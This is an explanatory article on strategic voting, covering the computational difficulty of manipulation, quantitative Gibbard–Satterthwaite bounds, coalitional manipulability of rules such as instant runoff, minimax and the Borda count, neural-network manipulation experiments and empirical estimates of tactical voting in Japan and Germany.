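Voting rules differ a good deal in how often a false ballot would benefit the voter, how hard such a ballot is to find and how many voters would cast one. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not cover these questions.

### Finding the right false ballot

Bartholdi, Tovey and Trick (1989), in *The Computational Difficulty of Manipulating an Election*, asked how much work faces a voter who knows everyone else's ballot and wants to elect a particular option, c. For plurality rule, the Borda count, minimax and Copeland's rule (which scores each option by its head-to-head wins minus its defeats), a simple procedure is enough:

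1. Rank c first.
2. Look for an option that can take the next place without stopping c from winning, and put it there.
3. Repeat until the ballot is full. If no remaining option fits, no ballot can elect c.

The last claim holds because, under these rules, an option's score depends only on which options the voter ranks below it, and ranking more options below it never lowers its score. Suppose the procedure gets stuck although some other ballot elects c. Let u be the unplaced option that this other ballot ranks highest, so that the ballot ranks all the other unplaced options below u. If the procedure placed u next, only those options would be below it, and u's score would be no higher than on the ballot that elects c. The procedure could therefore have placed u next, which contradicts its being stuck.

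The procedure fails for a variant of Copeland's rule, used by some chess federations, that breaks ties by adding up the scores of the opponents each tied player defeated. Under this rule, moving an option up a ballot can help every rival that beat it, so the voter cannot place options one at a time. Bartholdi and colleagues proved that finding a ballot that elects c under this rule is NP-complete, which means most computer scientists believe no fast method solves every case.

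Their proof turns a logic puzzle into a tournament. The puzzle is to make a set of statements, such as "P, or Q, or not R", all true at once. Each statement becomes a player who ties with another player, c, only if all three of the statement's terms win their remaining games, in which each term plays its opposite (P plays "not P"). Player c wins outright exactly when every statement has a losing term, and treating the losing terms as true solves the puzzle. Bartholdi and colleagues suggested that this kind of difficulty could protect elections in practice.

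NP-completeness gives only weak protection against strategic voting, because it describes how the work grows in the hardest cases as the number of options increases. With five options there are only 120 strict rankings, and the winner is easy to compute, so a voter can try them all. With ten options there are about 3.6 million, which a computer can still check. A problem that is hard in the worst cases can also be easy in most others.

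### How many profiles one voter can manipulate

Quantitative versions of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem give lower bounds on how often a false ballot can succeed, assuming that all profiles of strict rankings are equally likely. Friedgut, Kalai and colleagues (2011) proved in *A Quantitative Version of the Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem for Three Alternatives* that if a rule for three options is far from being a dictatorship and far from letting only two options win, a random false ballot from a random voter has a non-negligible probability of getting that voter a preferred result.

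Isaksson, Kindler and Mossel (2009), in *The Geometry of Manipulation*, gave an explicit bound for neutral rules with n voters and q options, where q is at least four. The share of manipulable profiles is at least

10⁻⁴ ε² n⁻³ q⁻³⁰.

Here ε measures how far the rule is from a dictatorship, as the smallest share of profiles in which the winner would have to change to make some voter a dictator. For plurality rule with four options and many voters, ε is close to three quarters. With 1,000 voters, the bound is then less than one profile in 10³¹.

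The number is therefore useless as an estimate. The bound matters because it shrinks only as a power of n and q, while the number of profiles grows exponentially with n. So a neutral rule that is far from dictatorship cannot confine manipulation to an exponentially small share of profiles. Isaksson and colleagues conclude that computational hardness cannot hide manipulations completely. *A quantitative Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem without neutrality* (Mossel and Rácz, 2011) extends the result to non-neutral rules and to any number of options from three upwards.

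For familiar rules, the true share is far larger than the bound. Xia showed in 2023 that if all rankings are equally likely, the chance that a group of B voters out of n can manipulate many standard rules is of the order of B/√n, until it levels off. For a single voter, this means roughly one profile in 100 with 10,000 voters and one in 1,000 with a million. *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules* examines the same model with three options. In an electorate of a million, a group of 2,000 can very probably manipulate plurality rule or the Borda count. A group of fewer than 250 is less likely to be able to manipulate the Borda count than plurality rule.

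These small groups succeed because the model makes nearly every contest close, for the reasons given in the discussion of majority cycles. Real electorates lean towards some options, so a group usually has to be a sizeable fraction of the voters to change a result.

### What groups of voters can do

A rule is coalitionally manipulable in a profile if some group can elect an option that all its members prefer to the honest winner, while everyone else votes honestly. The following 100 voters show how much depends on the rule:

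| Voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | A | B | C |
| 45 | B | A | C |
| 15 | C | A | B |

Option A is the Condorcet winner, beating B by 55 to 45 and C by 85 to 15.

- Plurality rule elects B. C's 15 supporters prefer A to B and can elect A by voting for it.
- The Borda count elects A by 140 points to B's 130. B's 45 supporters can "bury" A by ranking it last, which cuts A's total to 95 and elects B.
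- Minimax also elects A, and the same trick works. A now loses to C by 60 to 40, which is a heavier defeat than B's loss to A by 55 to 45, so B wins.
- Instant runoff repeatedly removes the option with the fewest first places. C goes out and A beats B. B's supporters could win only by getting A removed first, but A has 40 first places, and the last of three options can never have more than a third. None of these 40 places comes from B's supporters, so they cannot take any away.

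Burying can also backfire. If A's supporters respond by ranking B last, C beats A by 60 to 40 and B by 55 to 45. Minimax and the Borda count then elect C, although 85 of the 100 voters like C least.

In *Statistical Evaluation of Voting Rules* (2015), Green-Armytage, Tideman and Cosman measured how often opportunities for strategic voting arise. They took 610 German opinion surveys from 1977 to 2008, with a median of 1,012 respondents, and built an election from every set of three politicians whom respondents had rated, which gave 126,637 elections. The last column shows how often honest voting elects the politician with the highest total rating.

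| Rule | Manipulable by some group (%) | Elects the highest-rated option (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 2.0 | 94 |
| Condorcet winner, otherwise instant runoff | 2.0 | 95 |
| Minimax | 15.4 | 95 |
| Plurality rule | 22.5 | 90 |
| Condorcet winner, otherwise Borda count (Black's rule) | 23.1 | 95 |
| Approval voting | 28.1 | 95 |
| Borda count | 37.7 | 95 |

Instant runoff and its Condorcet-consistent version were also the non-dictatorial rules most resistant to strategic voting on profiles from other sources, including American surveys and computer models with 99 voters. The percentages include every election in which some group could gain by voting strategically, no matter how large the group had to be or how much it had to know, so they overstate the danger in practice.

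Green-Armytage and colleagues proved that changing a voting rule to elect the Condorcet winner whenever there is one does not make it easier to manipulate, provided a majority can elect any option under the original rule by coordinating its ballots. Most rules meet this condition.

1. No majority prefers another option to w, since it could then elect that option. Leaving ties aside, w is the Condorcet winner, so w also wins under the modified rule.
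2. Suppose a group would rather have y. Its members already rank y above w and are a minority, so they cannot make y the Condorcet winner.
3. If their false ballots create a cycle, the modified rule falls back on the original one, under which those ballots do not elect y.

Making the Borda count Condorcet-consistent reduces the share of manipulable elections from 37.7 to 23.1 per cent. The same change makes no difference to instant runoff with three options, because whenever some group can manipulate an election under instant runoff, some group can also manipulate it under the Condorcet-consistent version.

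### Why instant runoff resists groups

Durand (2025), in *Why Instant-Runoff Voting Is So Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation*, explains the pattern with a model in which each voter adopts the same fixed ranking with probability θ and otherwise picks a ranking at random. This gives the option at the top of the fixed ranking an advantage. Each voting rule has a threshold value of θ. As the electorate grows, the share of manipulable profiles approaches 100 per cent if θ is below the threshold and zero if it is above.

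Under plurality rule with m options, a share θ + (1 − θ)/m of the voters rank x first, while (1 − θ)/2 prefer any given rival to x. If the voters who prefer the rival all vote for it, they can defeat x when they outnumber those who rank x first. With five options, this happens when θ is below 3/13, or about 23 per cent.

Under minimax, if the supporters of y rank x last, x still gets the votes of everyone who ranks it above both y and z when it is compared with any third option z. This share is θ + (1 − θ)/3, however many options there are, because a random ranking puts x above two given rivals a third of the time. When θ is above 1/7, this is larger than the share who prefer y to x, which is (1 − θ)/2.

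Durand (2026), in *Which Voting Rules Are More Resilient to Coalitional Manipulation?*, calculates the thresholds for all the standard rules that use rankings. A lower threshold means a smaller advantage for x is enough to make manipulation impossible.

| Rule | 3 options (%) | 5 options (%) | 10 options (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instant runoff | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Runoff between the top two | 0 | 9.1 | 14.9 |
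| Minimax | 14.3 | 14.3 | 14.3 |
| Kemeny rule | 14.3 | 20.0 | 22.9 |
| Plurality rule | 14.3 | 23.1 | 28.6 |
| Black's rule | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| Borda count | 25.0 | 50.0 | 72.7 |

Split Cycle has the same threshold as minimax. In this model, no Condorcet-consistent rule has a higher, and therefore worse, threshold than Black's, which is 25 per cent. Plurality rule's threshold exceeds 25 per cent when there are more than six options.

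Instant runoff has a threshold of zero because x then has more than an equal share of first places in every set of options that includes it, meaning more than half against one rival, more than a third against two, and so on. Durand calls such an option a Super Condorcet Winner and proves that no group of voters can manipulate instant runoff when there is one. The same is true of several Condorcet-consistent versions of the rule, so a rule can have this protection and still always elect the Condorcet winner when one exists.

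Durand tested these ideas on film ratings by Netflix users and on ballots from 162 political elections, with three to eleven options and at least 1,000 voters in each profile. Random tie-breaking and completion of partial rankings produced more than 10,000 profiles of each kind. Instant runoff was immune to strategic voting by groups in 95.9 per cent of the Netflix profiles and 96.3 per cent of the political ones. Nearly all of these profiles were immune because they had a Super Condorcet Winner.

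With five options, the order of the rules in the table closely matches their order in both collections, although the political profiles were much less manipulable overall. The model is less accurate for some rules that rely on last-place rankings. The model also depends on the electorate leaning towards one option. If all rankings are equally likely, nearly every large election is manipulable under most rules. *Super Condorcet Winners and Limit Coalitional Manipulability of IRV* (2026) notes that instant runoff with three options is one of the few known exceptions.

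### One voter with limited information

In a committee, a single member can change the result, but she rarely knows exactly how the others will vote. Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit (2024), in *Learning to Manipulate Under Limited Information*, trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to choose a ballot for one voter in elections with 5 to 21 voters and three to six candidates. Each network received the voter's utilities and one kind of information about the profile, such as the number of first places for each candidate or the winner of each head-to-head contest. They measured success by the average gain over honest voting, as a fraction of the difference in utility between the voter's best and worst candidates.

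The profiles were generated in three ways: with independent random utilities, with voters and candidates at random points on a plane, and with rankings scattered around a common one. Minimax and Split Cycle were the least manipulable of the eight rules overall. When voters and candidates were points on a plane, even the best networks did no better than honest voting under either rule. The Borda count and Black's rule, which uses the Borda count when there is no Condorcet winner, were highly manipulable.

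A voter who knew every ballot had more opportunities to gain by voting strategically under instant runoff than under some other rules, but the networks could exploit few of them. Networks given only the winner under honest voting still achieved 30 to 40 per cent of the best possible gain under instant runoff. Under minimax and Split Cycle, networks with the same information gained almost nothing or did worse than by voting honestly.

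The ranking of the rules therefore depends on who is manipulating. Minimax does better than instant runoff against one committee member and worse against a large coordinated group. Minimax probably does not resist the networks just because Condorcet winners are common in the model with points on a plane, since Stable Voting also always elects them and did not resist the networks as well.

How much a network gained also depended on the kind of information it had. In the other two models, a network that knew the winner of each head-to-head contest did better on average than honest voting under all eight rules. With six candidates, first-place totals helped little except under plurality rule. The networks also learned to manipulate Nanson's rule, which repeatedly removes options with below-average Borda scores. Finding a ballot that elects a chosen option under this rule is NP-hard, but a voter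 can do better than honest voting on average without solving the hardest cases.

Everyone else voted honestly in these experiments, so the results do not show what happens when the whole committee votes tactically. The experiments also used at most six candidates, and the networks achieved a smaller share of the best possible gain as candidates were added.

### How many people vote tactically

In real elections, a voter who is willing to vote tactically often has no reason to, because her favourite is one of the two front-runners and her tactical vote would be the same as her honest one. Counting only the voters who desert their favourite therefore understates how many think tactically, though only the desertions change the vote totals.

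Kawai and Watanabe (2013), in *Inferring Strategic Voting*, used data from Japanese general elections to estimate that between 63.4 and 84.9 per cent of voters were strategic. Only 1.4 to 4.2 per cent of these strategic voters, or at most about 3.6 per cent of all voters, voted for someone other than their favourite. The estimates are ranges because the model allows more than one outcome for the same preferences.

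German voters cast one vote for a party and another for a constituency candidate, and the candidate with the most votes wins the seat. Spenkuch (2013), in *On the Extent of Strategic Voting*, used the incentives of this system to estimate that about 35 per cent of voters abandon their favourite candidate if she is out of contention. This is compatible with the much smaller Japanese figure, because the 35 per cent applies only to voters whose favourite is out of contention. If they made up a tenth of the electorate, for example, 3.5 per cent of all voters would abandon their favourite.

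It also means that most people whose favourite has little chance of winning still vote for her. In *Expressive vs. strategic voters*, Spenkuch (2018) found that the German results are not explained by either of two common theories, that people vote to affect the outcome or that they get satisfaction from supporting their favourite. He also could not divide voters neatly into sincere and strategic ones. In *Strategic voting in German constituencies*, Herrmann and Pappi studied surveys from the 1998 and 2002 German elections and found that voters used sophisticated tactics when they had a chance of influencing the constituency result.

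Kyung (2024), in *Strategic Voting in Japan and South Korea*, counted people as strategic voters if they voted for a party they liked less than their favourite. The study found more of them in Japan than in South Korea, contrary to the usual stereotypes of the two countries. This definition leaves out people who are willing to vote strategically but whose favourite party is a front-runner.

The Japanese and German estimates are weak evidence of how people would vote under a Condorcet-consistent rule. In a constituency that elects one member by plurality, the usual tactic is to vote for a front-runner instead of a favourite who has little chance, which requires only a rough idea of who is ahead. Under minimax, the tactic is burying, or insincerely ranking a strong rival below a weak one, which requires more information and risks electing the weak candidate. Green-Armytage and colleagues note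 that the long-run effects of burying are poorly understood, because the rules commonly used to elect a single winner give voters no reason to do it.
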